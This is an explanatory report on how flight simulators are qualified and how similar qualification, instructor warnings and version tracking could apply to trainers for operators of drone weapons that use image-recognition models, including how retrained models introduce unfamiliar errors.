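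In May 1997, a senior technical manager at American Airlines warned in a memo that its simulators did not accurately reproduce the aircraft's behavior at high angles of attack. He thought the training was "very likely" to give pilots a false sense of confidence. The next month, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote that simulators were particularly inaccurate at large sideslip angles.

American Airlines' head of simulator engineering later said that the manoeuvres had stayed within valid data and that the airline had not altered the manufacturer's tables. The FAA had been unable to check the manoeuvres because manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for them. The airline may have been counting wind-tunnel data as valid.

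If the airline was right, a chart of angle of attack and sideslip would have shown nothing wrong with the exercise, because the problem was a script that switched off the controls, and the tables could have been accurate throughout. The FAA's 2018 guidance covers this case separately, requiring the instructor's station to display an explanation when a simulator needs a malfunction or a disabled function to produce an upset. A drone trainer that deletes the box around a tank should likewise show the instructor whether a script or the recognition model caused the miss. Otherwise the instructor may explain a scripted error as a real weakness.

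American Airlines changed the exercise after the accident. The simulator now puts the aircraft at an unusual angle and freezes, the instructor discusses the situation, and the pilot then recovers with working controls. The NTSB thought that simpler equipment, such as a computer screen or a simulator without motion, might sometimes be better for teaching awareness of upsets because it would be less likely to introduce incorrect information.

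### Training that stopped at the stall warning

For years, instructors usually avoided teaching false stall behavior by leaving full stalls out of simulator training. The high-altitude exercise in Flight Safety Foundation's *Airplane Upset Recovery Training Aid* (2016) has crews recover at the first sign of an impending stall, and is "not intended to train an actual jet upset or full stall".

Simulator training that stayed within the reliable data left pilots without practice in a full stall. The recovery they learned emphasised adding thrust and losing as little height as possible, which can work before the wing stalls. Once it has stalled, the pilot has to lower the nose and accept the loss of height.

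In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, after the captain responded to the stall warning by pulling back on the controls. Fifty people died. The next year Congress required stall and upset training for airline pilots, and the FAA set March 2019 as the deadline for any simulator used in these exercises to have specific approval. In later guidance on stalls, the FAA made reducing the angle of attack the most important action and told examiners not to set a fixed limit on altitude loss. Part of what the old training taught wrongly therefore came from the standard for passing, which better aerodynamic tables would not have changed.

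Full stalls are hard to simulate. One training company accounts for about 120 parameters, according to Aerospace America. Older simulators often modeled a perfectly symmetrical aircraft that stalled straight ahead, but a real one may suddenly drop a wing. Jeffery Schroeder, the FAA's chief adviser on flight simulation, told the Flight Safety Foundation that no aircraft stalls the same way twice, so the new models include some randomness.

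*Negative transfer of training* describes a fear among some training experts that pilots who practise past the warning, waiting for a full stall to develop, will learn to suppress their response to alarms. Drone instructors face a similar difficulty when they ask trainees to leave a wrong label uncorrected so that the trainees can see what happens.

### Forty-five pilots and three versions of a stall

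An imperfect model can still train pilots well. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues trained three groups of 15 airline pilots, each group on a different simulated Boeing 737 stall.

| Model | How engineers built it | Behaviour in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | existing simulator data, with stronger shaking | mostly nose up and down, with little roll |
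| Representative | wind-tunnel data from similar aircraft, calculation and a test pilot's advice | random rolling and yawing |
| Specific | flight data from hundreds of 737 stalls | random rolling, matched to flight tests |

All the pilots trained until they were proficient and then took a test on the specific model, which stood in for the real aircraft. The stick shaker warns pilots of a stall by vibrating the control column. The researchers kept it off until the stall was complete so that the pilots would not learn to ignore it.

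The average pilot reached the desired standard whichever model they had trained on. The researchers found no significant difference in instructors' ratings or in how often pilots stalled again during recovery. In the low-altitude test, recovery times differed by an average of 2.8 seconds between the groups trained on the representative and specific models. The researchers concluded that a model built without flight data for the particular aircraft looked feasible for training.

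This reassurance is limited because the experiment, with 15 pilots in each group, could have missed a moderate difference, and because nobody stalled a real 737. Rogers, Boquet and colleagues had earlier noted, in an FAA-funded experiment on upset recovery, that apparently no research had shown that this kind of simulator training carried over to an aircraft in flight. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that a difficult model may expose weaknesses in a below-average pilot that an easy one would not.

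The simulator also hid some mistakes. During one recovery at high altitude, a pilot's abrupt movements produced swings of more than 1 g, the normal pull of gravity. He would have felt these swings in an aircraft but could hardly feel them in the simulator, so the researchers advised instructors to watch for them on the instruments.

Nine test pilots, eight of whom had stalled a 737 or its military version, disagreed about which simulated stalls were realistic. When they rated how effective a stall model would be for training, some gave it 1 out of 7 and others gave the same model 6 for the same task. Some thought a strong roll would be negative training because their aircraft had not rolled that far, while others had seen such rolls and wanted pilots to be ready for them. The researchers suggested showing pilots one typical stall and one extreme one.

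Before this training, the researchers had also surprised the airline pilots during a supposed familiarisation flight. A 74-knot tailwind built up in five seconds and stalled the aircraft near the ground. All 45 pilots had just heard a briefing on the correct recovery, but only 10 carried it out properly. One kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it. The briefing alone was not enough, and neither was the general warning given to the Berlin students whose automated aid missed a fault.

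The result is encouraging for teaching operators a procedure on an imperfect simulator. Pilots can use the same basic recovery in almost any stall, so the simulated stall doesn't have to be exact. A drone operator can likewise learn to look for independent evidence before accepting a label, even if the simulator renders snow poorly. But the operator also has to learn when to doubt the recognition model, and that requires the simulated errors to occur in the same conditions as the real ones.

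### Why a recognition model has no such chart

Two angles don't fully describe a stall. Foster and colleagues found that the simulated aircraft's behaviour also depended on how quickly the pilot moved the controls and how the aircraft had reached its current angles. But engineers agree that these two angles matter most, and instruments or software can give their exact values at every moment.

Nobody has agreed on which conditions should define the equivalent validated range for a recognition model. Viewing angle and distance are easy to measure. The amount of snow is harder to measure, and how closely a field resembles those in the training images has no standard unit. The list would also have to include the type of vehicle, its temperature, its camouflage and the camera's processing. Ten such conditions, each divided into five bands, would give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Testing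 each with 20 pairs of real and rendered frames would take about 195 million pairs.

Estimating results between tested points is also riskier for a recognition model than for an aircraft. In ordinary flight, the forces at an angle of attack of 9 degrees are usually close to the average of those at 8 and 10, because the airflow changes gradually. A recognition model may detect a tank at two distances and miss it halfway between them because there is a tree behind it. Successful tests on either side of an untested point therefore justify less confidence than they would on an aircraft's chart.

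Engineers could try to measure directly how unfamiliar an image is to a model. Software can compare the model's internal values for a new image with those for images on which the team has checked it, and flag large differences. But those values come from the model whose judgement is in question. If it has learned to treat two different vehicles alike, the comparison may miss the difference too.

### Warning the instructor

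As in aviation, the simulator must still alert the instructor when it leaves the range that engineers have checked. A drone trainer could do this without a complete chart of that range. Its developers would record the conditions of every paired test of the recognition model, and the software would compare each new scene with that record.

| Confidence | Evidence for a flight simulator | Possible equivalent for a drone trainer |
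|---|---|---|
| High | flight tests | the model made the same errors on real and rendered images in similar conditions |
| Moderate | wind-tunnel tests or reliable calculation | measurements support the rendering, but nobody has compared the model's errors |
| Low | extrapolation | nobody has checked the rendering or the errors |

If the paired tests stopped at 3 kilometres and a trainee's drone camera is pointed at a truck 4 kilometres away, the instructor's screen would show low confidence. The exercise could continue, but the instructor shouldn't mark the trainee down for trusting or doubting the simulator's label. In the debrief, the instructor should explain that the real model might have labelled the truck differently. Only the instructor should see the warning, because it would give trainees a clue they wouldn't get from the real weapon.

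The FAA also requires a record of the pilot's control inputs, because a recovery may last only seconds and the instructor can't follow everything live. For the same reason, a drone trainer should save its warnings with the labels and the operator's responses. Instructors can then repeat a class's snow practice with real recordings if most of it took place at low confidence.

A system like this can warn only about conditions that its developers chose to record. If they logged distance, angle and snowfall but not mud, the display would show high confidence for a mud-covered tank that the real model would miss. The display should therefore list the conditions it compares, so the instructor can see that mud isn't one of them.

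## Qualifying a simulator before it is used to certify operators

A low-confidence warning is useful only if someone has already established where the simulator is accurate. In civil aviation, a regulator checks this before training starts and issues a qualification, a formal finding that the simulator is accurate enough for named training tasks. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), US airlines have been able since 1980 to use the best simulators for up to 100% of FAA-required training and testing. Pilots may therefore be carrying passengers the first time they fly a type of airliner they have not flown before.

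### How civil qualification works

The US rules for qualifying flight simulators are in Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), gives the text as of July 2026. The airline or training centre that sponsors the simulator normally has to start by supplying the manufacturer's flight-test recordings from the real aircraft, including the pilot's control inputs, the weather, and the aircraft's weight and balance. Engineers can then repeat the flight in the simulator.

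The sponsor compares the simulator's flight with the aircraft's in a document called the qualification test guide. For each test, the guide gives the conditions, the aircraft's data, the simulator's result and the tolerance, which is how far the result may differ from the data. In a normal take-off, for example, the simulator must stay within 3 knots of the aircraft's airspeed and 20 feet of its height.

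Another test checks how the controls feel. An engineer moves the control column, lets go and records how it swings before it settles. Under one method that the FAA accepts, the simulator's column must first cross the centre within 10% of the real column's time. The next full swing may differ by up to 20%, and the one after that by up to 30%. Suppose these two swings last one second each in the real column, but 0.7 and 1.3 seconds in the simulator. The simulator fails even though the average matches, because evaluators compare each swing separately and the first is too short.

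Part 60 also forbids developers from making the simulation correct only at the test points. Without that rule, they could adjust a simulator until it passed every test and leave it wrong at the speeds in between.

In addition to the measurements, a pilot qualified on the aircraft must fly the simulator through all the relevant tasks, and the sponsor must confirm in writing that the simulator represents the aircraft within the normal range of flight. The FAA then runs its own evaluation with one of its own pilots.

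A simulator that passes receives a level from A to D and a list of approved tasks. Landings in a level A simulator can't count. Landings in a level B simulator can count only in recurrent training, while those in level C and D simulators can also count in initial training. Only levels C and D can qualify for full stalls, which the FAA added after the Colgan crash, and they need specific approval. The FAA may grant level C to a simulator that was submitted for level D and failed only the sound test.

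The checks continue for as long as the simulator is in use. Staff must do a functional check in the 24 hours before a session, and the sponsor inspects the simulator four times a year. The FAA normally returns every 12 months for about four hours. Its evaluators repeat 8 to 15 of the measured tests and spend most of the visit flying representative tasks. They can also arrive unannounced and watch a lesson.

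Instructors must log every fault they find. Nobody may use the simulator for a task that depends on a broken part, and the sponsor normally has 30 days to repair the part. Moving the simulator to another location, however near, cancels its qualification until the FAA restores it.

Other countries have similar systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, publishes qualification criteria in Document 9625, a manual that Part 60 cites as an internationally recognised standard. The FAA can accept another country's evaluation under a bilateral agreement.

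Europe is moving away from fixed levels. *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a framework introduced in 2026 that qualifies simulators by their capabilities. Each device will have a "capability signature", and EASA's *ED Decision 2026/006/R* (2026) refers to a "task-to-tool" method for using devices in training. The qualification test guide remains, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The existing standards stay in force until the new rules apply on 30 April 2028, according to afm.aero's *EASA introduces capability-based FSTD qualification framework in 2026* (2026).

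The European approach may suit drone trainers better than a single level would. A device with excellent radio simulation but poor thermal images could be suitable for teaching crews to report a doubtful label, but not for teaching them to judge when a label is doubtful.

### How the Pentagon accredits simulations

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a more general process for all kinds of simulations, which Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024) divides into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that developers built what they specified. Validation checks how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation is acceptable for that use.

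A drone trainer could pass verification and still fail validation. If its specification gives the wrong emissivity for a tank's deck, the trainer can match the specification exactly and still show thermal crossover at the wrong hour.

The instruction requires a record of the simulation's version, its intended use, the sources and dates of its data, and its limitations. For validation, it gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on how simulations represent foreign forces and each military service the final say on its own forces, and it makes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency responsible for terrain. A rendered scene with a Russian tank and an American truck in a wood could therefore involve three organisations, none of which would necessarily check how a recognition model labels the finished picture.

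The instruction sets no common tolerances, because each programme is meant to adapt the process to its own use. It doesn't mention artificial intelligence or specify how closely a simulated recognition model should match the real one. A separate manual, DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations that support weapons testing rather than training.

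### When a simulated air strike counts

Joint terminal attack controllers (JTACs) are the closest military parallel to licensed pilots. A JTAC works near the front and directs aircraft attacking targets close to friendly troops. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) lists the events JTACs must complete every six months to stay current. Some may be completed in an accredited simulator, while others require a real aircraft, with or without dropping a weapon.

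| Event | Number in six months | Can a simulator count? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on coordinates | 1 | yes |
| Attack on a target the aircrew must find | 1 | no |
| Control of fixed-wing aircraft | 2 | for one of the two |
| Attack at night | 1 | yes, with a real aircraft at least every 12 months |
| Attack with a real weapon release | 1 | no |

One event can meet several of these requirements. The manual doesn't explain why the first two rows differ, but the difference makes sense. An attack on coordinates depends mainly on passing the right numbers. In the other kind, the JTAC has to talk the aircrew onto an object that both may see imperfectly, so the details of the real scene matter more.

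Accreditation follows the same divisions. In May 2023 a mixed-reality trainer from MVRsimulation received approval for attacks on coordinates, night attacks, urban attacks and several other types, according to Halldale's *MVRsimulation's XR JTAC Simulator Achieves Full Accreditation*. The headline calls the accreditation "full", but the list does not include attacks on a target the aircrew must find. Shephard Media's *MVRsimulation's mixed-reality JTAC simulator achieves full accreditation* (2023) describes the trainer as the first mixed-reality device that JTACs could use to log controls they would otherwise have to carry out live.

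Accrediting the device may not be enough for an event to count. Certified events on the U.S. Marine Corps' Supporting Arms Virtual Trainer require a certifying official from the trainee's command to take part.

### A template for learned weapons

Part 60 tests whether a simulator behaves like an aircraft, and the JTAC system approves simulators for particular tasks. A trainer for the operators of a learned weapon would need both kinds of check, plus a test of whether the simulated recognition model makes the same mistakes as the real one. The following template is inferred from these practices and is not an existing standard.

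| Requirement | What evaluators would need | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference recordings | raw frames from the weapon's own sensor, with the true positions of objects | flight-test data |
| Agreement on failures | a match on individual errors as well as average accuracy | separate tolerances for each swing of the column |
| Separate approvals | a decision for each failure type in each sensor condition | lists of approved tasks |
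| Stated model version | the exact recognition model and software the evaluators tested | the DoD accreditation record |
| Out-of-range warning | a display that alerts the instructor to unchecked conditions | FAA rules for upset training |
| Live events | real flights for whatever the trainer can't show | JTAC currency rules |

The reference recordings should come from the same type of camera the weapon uses and include enough information to rebuild each scene, such as the weather and how recently each engine ran. The evaluators should withhold some recordings from the developers. Otherwise, the developers could adjust the rendering until the model's failures matched the real ones only on the test frames, much as a flight simulator could be correct only at its test points.

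The paired-scene test is needed to check whether the simulator and real flights agree on individual failures. The pass mark should allow for how much the model's misses vary between real flights.

A simulator needs separate approvals for reproducing missed targets, wrong labels and lost tracks, because these errors have different causes. It may render a tank well enough that the model misses it at the same distance as in the field, but omit the rocks that the model labels as tanks there. A single approval for "target recognition" would not show that the simulator reproduces only the first of these errors.

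The certificate should name the model version because another version may fail in different situations. After an update, the evaluators should decide what to test again.

Experienced operators should also try the simulator, as pilots do when civil flight simulators are qualified. They may notice a map that updates late or a radio that works better than the real one. But they can't judge how the model will label a rendered image, so their approval can't replace the paired test.

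### A thermal trainer that passes by day and fails at dusk

Suppose an army wants to certify drone operators on a trainer that feeds rendered thermal images to the same model they use in the field. The evaluators decide to test how often the model misses vehicles in the daytime, when most are clearly warmer than the ground, and during thermal crossover, when that difference nearly disappears.

To pass, the results must show with 95% confidence that the trainer reproduces more than 70% of the model's real misses and that more than 70% of the trainer's misses also occur in reality. All the numbers are invented.

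| | Daytime | Thermal crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Paired scenes, one vehicle in each | 400 | 200 |
| Missed in the real frame | 50 | 90 |
| Missed in the rendered frame | 48 | 86 |
| Missed in both | 41 | 43 |
| Share of real misses reproduced | 82% | 48% |
| Share of simulated misses that are real | 85% | 50% |

The trainer narrowly passes the daytime test. It matched 41 misses out of 50 and would have failed with 40. A trainer that really reproduced 70% of misses would match 41 or more about 4% of the time.

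For crossover, the model finds 55% of the vehicles in the real frames and 57% in the rendered ones, so the averages match closely. It misses 43 of the same vehicles in both sets, but about 39 shared misses would be expected by chance if the two sets of misses were unrelated. Operators can therefore learn from the trainer that crossover is difficult, but almost nothing about which vehicles the model will miss.

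The certificate would therefore cover missed vehicles in the daytime, within the distances and weather that the evaluators tested. It would exclude false labels, which nobody has tested yet, and missed vehicles during crossover. The training centre could still use dusk scenarios for practising radio calls or switching to another sensor, but not to certify that an operator knows when to distrust the thermal picture.

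Operators would learn about crossover from replayed recordings and then take part in a live flight at dusk, with parked vehicles in known positions. The army could borrow the JTAC rule and let simulated daytime events count every six months while requiring a live crossover flight at least once a year. An operator who had completed only the daytime course would need a second qualified person present at dusk.

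The instructor's warning should appear when the simulated vehicle and the ground are close in temperature. It should also appear for a set period around sunrise and sunset, and whenever the weather falls outside the tested range, because the simulator may calculate the temperature difference wrongly. For example, it might show a tank 5 °C warmer than the grass when a real one would already have faded into the background.

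If developers later correct the vehicles' heat calculations without altering the daytime images, the evaluators could repeat only the crossover test. They should use new scenes, because the developers may have tuned the trainer to the old ones.

### Objections and replies

An army may not want evaluators to see when its model fails, and a supplier may not want to hand over the model. Evaluators with security clearance could test the model and give instructors a list of approved tasks without the failure rates. The JTAC trainer's accreditation is a partial precedent, since the accreditation memo is marked as controlled information but trade magazines published the list of approved tasks. Withholding the test results protects the data but prevents outsiders from checking whether the approval was justified.

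If the supplier offers only a stand-in model, the evaluators also need evidence about the stand-in. Part 60 sometimes allows a comparison with the manufacturer's engineering simulator instead of an aircraft, generally with 40% of the usual tolerance, so an airspeed tolerance of 3 knots would shrink to 1.2. The manufacturer must also have validated its engineering simulator against flight tests. A weapon supplier should likewise have to show that the stand-in and the fielded model fail on the same real frames, because even a perfect match between the trainer and the stand-in would not show that the trainer matches the fielded model.

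Real failures may also be too rare for a meaningful test. With the 70% pass mark, the test needs at least nine real misses, and if there are only nine, the simulator must match them all. If the model has missed only five vehicles in snow, matching all five would not be enough evidence.

In aviation, a simulator for a new aircraft can receive an interim qualification based on predicted data and a limited set of flight tests. This normally expires after two years. Interim approval of a drone trainer could let operators practise in simulated snow while the army collects more recordings, but it shouldn't let them be certified for snow. The FAA accepts some modelled data for simpler simulators because experienced developers' predictions have repeatedly matched later flight tests, but predictions of a recognition model's errors have no comparable record. For very rare failures, a scripted example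 can teach the right response, but the certificate should state that nobody has checked the conditions under which the failure occurs.

Cost is a harder problem. Testing ten conditions with 400 scenes each would take 4,000 pairs of filmed and rendered scenes, and some conditions would require waiting for the right weather. The army can reduce the number by testing only the errors that matter most and that operators can catch. The DoD instruction supports this, since it says the effort should reflect the importance and risk of the simulation's use. Replayed recordings would avoid the cost of rendering. If the army can't afford to test a condition, it should leave that condition off the certificate rather than assume the trainer works there.

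Suppliers and training centres also have an interest in passing their own simulators. In civil aviation, the sponsor still prepares the test guide and chooses the first pilot. If the tests take place at the manufacturer's factory, the sponsor must repeat at least a third of them at the training site. The FAA also runs its own evaluation, which the sponsor doesn't control. For simulations used in operational tests, DOT&E goes further and requires the test agency to set the acceptance criteria and make its own assessment. An army could have its test agency do the same for training simulators and keep the hidden recordings.

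The JTAC programme allows interim accreditation based on self-assessment. If the simulator later fails its three-yearly review, people who trained on it lose their JTAC qualification until they repeat the affected tasks on an approved simulator or in live training. This rule stops a bad approval from leaving unqualified people on duty indefinitely, but the disqualification may come years after the training, and the trainees bear much of the burden of someone else's mistake. A contract could make the supplier pay for the retraining.

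A certificate may create the false confidence it is meant to prevent. Patriot crews and their commanders took an entry-level certificate as proof of readiness for combat, and an operator could similarly read too much into a trainer's "accredited" label. Civil flight simulators qualified at the same level may also have met different standards, because one qualified before 31 May 2016 is generally allowed to keep meeting the standard it originally passed.

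Part 60 requires sponsors to display the statement of qualification in or beside the simulator. A drone simulator could display its exclusions just as prominently, and each operator's record could list the failures and conditions they have practised. A commander planning a mission at dusk would then see that an operator is certified only for daytime.

Qualification tests the simulator rather than the course taught on it. A simulator could reproduce every one of the model's misses correctly while an instructor gives away the answers or never explains them. The FAA partly addresses this by requiring separate approval before an airline uses a qualified simulator in its training programme. For weapon operators, a similar second approval should depend on a test with real sensor images, in which trained operators catch more of the model's errors without rejecting many more correct labels.

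## Keeping the simulator in step with a retrained model

Once engineers retrain the recognition model, a certificate for the old version no longer shows that the simulator matches the weapon. Armed forces already struggle to keep simulators in step with equipment that changes far more slowly than these models do.

### Why simulators fall behind

Simulator developers can't finish copying a change until they have its final design, so they start late. They also need money, and GAO's *Contract Management* (2006) identified funding as the main obstacle for American flight simulators. In 1997 the US Air Force judged its simulators for four aircraft, including the F-15C and F-16 fighters, "obsolete or grossly non-concurrent", meaning they no longer matched the aircraft. Under Air Force rules, planners were supposed to fund simulator changes along with aircraft changes, but other purchases kept taking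 priority.

In the early 2000s, Army helicopter pilots were training on simulators built with technology from the late 1970s. Army officials told GAO that most pilots left flight school one proficiency level below the goal. The school met its goal after new simulators arrived, although the Army was overhauling the rest of the course at the same time.

The Air Force tried paying companies by the hour to own the simulators and keep them up to date. Funding still fell short, and the F-16 contractor pulled out. GAO warned that F-16 pilots could face a gap of more than two years in simulator training. It also found that Air Force and Army reviews of their contractors did not always measure whether the simulators matched the aircraft.

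Air Force Major General Marke Gibson told Congress that negative training begins as soon as simulator and aircraft "begin to break apart", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focus on the Positive*. The problem has continued with newer aircraft. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, in DOT&E's 2020 report, found that the laboratories and simulations used to test the fighter had changed very little and little change was planned.

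### Why a learned model is harder to follow

An aircraft upgrade usually comes with a new switch or display page and a revised manual, so the crew knows that something has changed. A retrained recognition model can use the same screen, rectangles and labels but mark different objects.

A model can also change much faster than a simulator. The 4th Infantry Division trained its models in about a week, while even the rapid redesign of the Apache trainer's simulation took 90 days. A model retrained every week would go through 12 versions in that time.

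That one week comes from an exercise and is not typical of fielded weapons. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set a target of deploying suppliers' latest models within 30 days of their public release, but the target applies mainly to general-purpose commercial models.

Sometimes the military replaces a model altogether. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran. By September, the Pentagon was set to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers' models within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

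Users of a language model, like users of an image detector, learn where it tends to go wrong, and much of that knowledge may not apply to its replacement. Replacing a model can affect many people at once. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, although many of them may never have to judge a label on an image.

### How a more accurate model can make the team worse

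Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when an AI improves but makes errors in different cases than before. They hired people online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled simple objects as defective or not. The correct labels were random, so players couldn't learn to do the task themselves, and all they could learn was which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

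Accepting a correct label earned a player 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted everything would break even on average.

Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the errors shrank to part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares, and these players did better than before. For others, Marvin began mislabelling objects it had previously labelled correctly. These players did worse than players would have with the original, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern.

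The players eventually recovered, but they saw their score after every object. A drone operator may never find out whether a distant "truck" was really a truck, so relearning could take much longer in the field.

Ordinary retraining can also change which cases a model gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using records on criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. Their compatibility score was the share of the first classifier's right answers that the second also got right. The second classifier was always better overall, but the scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

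The lowest scores are hard to reconcile with that definition, because a classifier that lost 60% of its predecessor's right answers would normally be less accurate, not more. The paper also says that the score is zero when all the errors are new, which would fit a measure of how many of the remaining errors are old. On either reading, retraining introduced many new errors. However, most updates to a fielded model would be smaller than the change from 200 examples to 5,000.

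### Fewer errors, but unfamiliar ones

Computer vision researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. In a hypothetical example, engineers run both versions on the same 1,000 objects, and the error rate falls from 10% with the old version to 8% with the new one.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
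| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version correctly labels 850 of the 900 objects that the old version labelled correctly, which gives a compatibility score of 94%. But 50 of its 80 errors (62.5%) are on objects that the old version got right. If those errors also have new causes, operators have never seen most of the mistakes they now have to catch.

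Suppose operators catch 80% of errors of a familiar kind and 20% of errors of a new kind. With the old version, they accept 20 wrong labels per 1,000. With the new version, they accept 6 of the 30 familiar errors and 40 of the 50 new ones. That makes 46, more than twice as many as before, even though the model makes a fifth fewer errors. To get back to 20, the operators would have to catch 72% of the new errors.

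The operators may also reject labels that the update has corrected. If they react to the 70 objects with corrected labels as they did before the update, they will reject 56 correct labels. A simulator that still teaches the old errors would reinforce this habit.

If training raised the catch rate for the new errors to 80%, operators would accept only 16 wrong labels per 1,000. The update is therefore worth having, as long as crews learn what has changed.

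### Training the model to keep its right answers

Developers can reduce the number of new errors. During training, a model normally receives a penalty, L, for each wrong or hesitant answer. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty:

L_c = L + λ × D

D equals L on examples that the old version got right and zero on the others, and λ sets how much D counts. If λ is 1, training penalizes a new mistake twice as much as one the old version also made. In their tests, developers could make an update somewhat more compatible with little drop in accuracy, but making it highly compatible could reduce accuracy much more.

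*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted this penalty to individual users, since people who have seen different cases have different expectations. One variant improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by 72% for one group of users but worsened it by 21% for another. Giving each crew its own model would also make an army's version records unmanageable, but developers might give extra weight to the conditions in which most crews work.

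The penalty only protects right answers on examples in the training data. If none of these shows a bus from above, the new version can start mislabelling such buses without penalty, so the army still has to compare the versions.

### From a new version to a training decision

The first step is to record which version is in use. The record should cover the confidence threshold and image processing as well as the model, because changing either can alter the boxes on the screen without any retraining. The weapon, the simulator and each operator's training file should all carry the version number. DOT&E reports that the F-35 programme keeps a comparable record of which test aircraft can run each software build.

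Testers then run both versions on a fixed set of scenes. Most of these should be real recordings with known objects, so that any difference comes from the model rather than the rendering. As in qualification, the engineers who retrain the model should not have access to the scenes. Testers also need fresh scenes of whatever prompted the update, such as a new enemy vehicle.

They should also run the retrained model on rendered copies of some scenes. Even if the old version failed on the same scenes in both real and rendered form, the new one may not, so the simulator could become less accurate without anyone changing it.

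Comparing the results case by case produces a table like the one above. The computer can do the counting, but people need to look at the 120 objects on which exactly one version was wrong to see whether the new errors have something in common. At two minutes per object, that takes four hours. If all 50 new errors are vehicles under trees, instructors can teach operators that pattern. If there is no visible pattern, instructors can tell operators only how often to expect the errors.

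| What the comparison shows | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| fewer errors, all of familiar kinds | a written notice that also explains where crews can rely on the labels more |
| new errors in conditions that operators can recognise | a short session using recordings of those errors |
| new types of label, or a replacement model with very different errors | full requalification of the operators and the simulator |
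| serious new errors that operators can't catch | a return to the engineers, or no use in those conditions |

In aviation, the U.S. Army already matches retraining to the size of the change. Apache pilots take one course when they move to a new version of the helicopter and another when they move to a new series, according to the Army's *PEO Aviation team trains pilots and maintainers on new Apache aircraft*. The courses combine lessons, simulator sessions and flights, and last from one to five weeks. A five-week course would not work for a model that changes every week, so most updates would have to be small enough that operators need only a notice or a session of an hour or two.

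Someone should set the threshold for each response before the results arrive, for example by requiring a session whenever one condition accounts for ten new errors. Otherwise a supplier with a deadline or a commander short of crews will be tempted to decide that a notice is enough.

Finally, instructors have to revise the exercises, withdrawing scripts for errors the update has fixed and writing new ones for errors it has introduced. The terrain may also need changing. DEVCOM Soldier Center aims to refresh a terrain model fully in under 48 hours, or to a limited extent in under four. If it reaches those targets, the terrain could keep up with a learned model that changes weekly, and finding time to train the crews would probably be the slowest step.

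### Direct use, batches and restrictions

Running the fielded software in the simulator removes one source of delay, because the simulator can receive each new version along with the weapon. Testers have already fed simulated target scenes into live Patriot air defence batteries, with their operators at the consoles, according to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*. Embedded training would use the weapon's own software similarly. But operators still have to encounter the new errors before they can learn them, and testers still have to compare real and rendered scenes again.

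Batching means saving up changes and releasing them together. The F-35 programme planned new software every six months, but every release had more flaws than expected, and some changes destabilised functions that had worked before. It then moved to a 12-month cycle. Raymond O'Toole, the acting head of the Pentagon's test office, told Congress he was "cautiously hopeful" the longer cycle would help, according to the DOD. He also warned that the military can't prepare crews thoroughly unless it keeps its training equipment up to date.

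If an army retrained a model every week but released it only every three months, crews would need one briefing instead of 13. They would also avoid errors that appeared and disappeared between releases. However, each release would differ more from the last, and an urgent correction could wait for months. The army could release urgent corrections separately and keep routine changes for the scheduled release.

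Restricting a new version to crews who have trained on it protects the others from unfamiliar errors, but it leaves several versions in service. GAO's *Patriot Modernization* described this problem in 2016, when the Army was preparing to train people on three versions of the Patriot at once. The changeover was to take eight years, and one aim of the Army's plan was to get every battalion in a brigade onto the same version quickly, so that they could train to the same standard. If neighbouring crews had different versions of a recognition model, they could see different labels on the same truck, and a soldier who moved between their units would have to learn which errors to expect from the other version.

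During a changeover, the weapon could also run both versions and mark any label on which they differ. In the invented example, this would mark about 120 labels in every 1,000, including all 50 new errors. Checking the marked labels at twenty seconds each would take about 40 minutes. A small drone may not have the computing power to run two models. If both versions give the same wrong label in the 30 cases that both get wrong, those errors would also go unmarked.

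### The case against waiting

Operators' knowledge of a model's errors can become out of date even if the model stays the same, because the enemy can change. Suppose the enemy welds sheet-metal roofs onto its tanks, and the old version starts labelling them as trucks. Its errors rise from 100 to 300 per 1,000 labels. If operators catch familiar and new errors at the same rates as before, they accept 20 of the 100 familiar errors and 160 of the 200 new ones, or 180 in total. If a retrained version recognises the roofed tanks and otherwise performs as in the table, even untrained operators would accept only 46 wrong labels. A commander in that position should use the update at once and train the crews as soon as possible.

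If the enemy hasn't changed, it makes more sense to delay the update for a week while operators train. Operators accept 20 wrong labels per 1,000 with the old version, 46 with the new version before training, and 16 with the new version after training. The delay would do little harm, while using the update straight away would more than double the number of wrong labels accepted.

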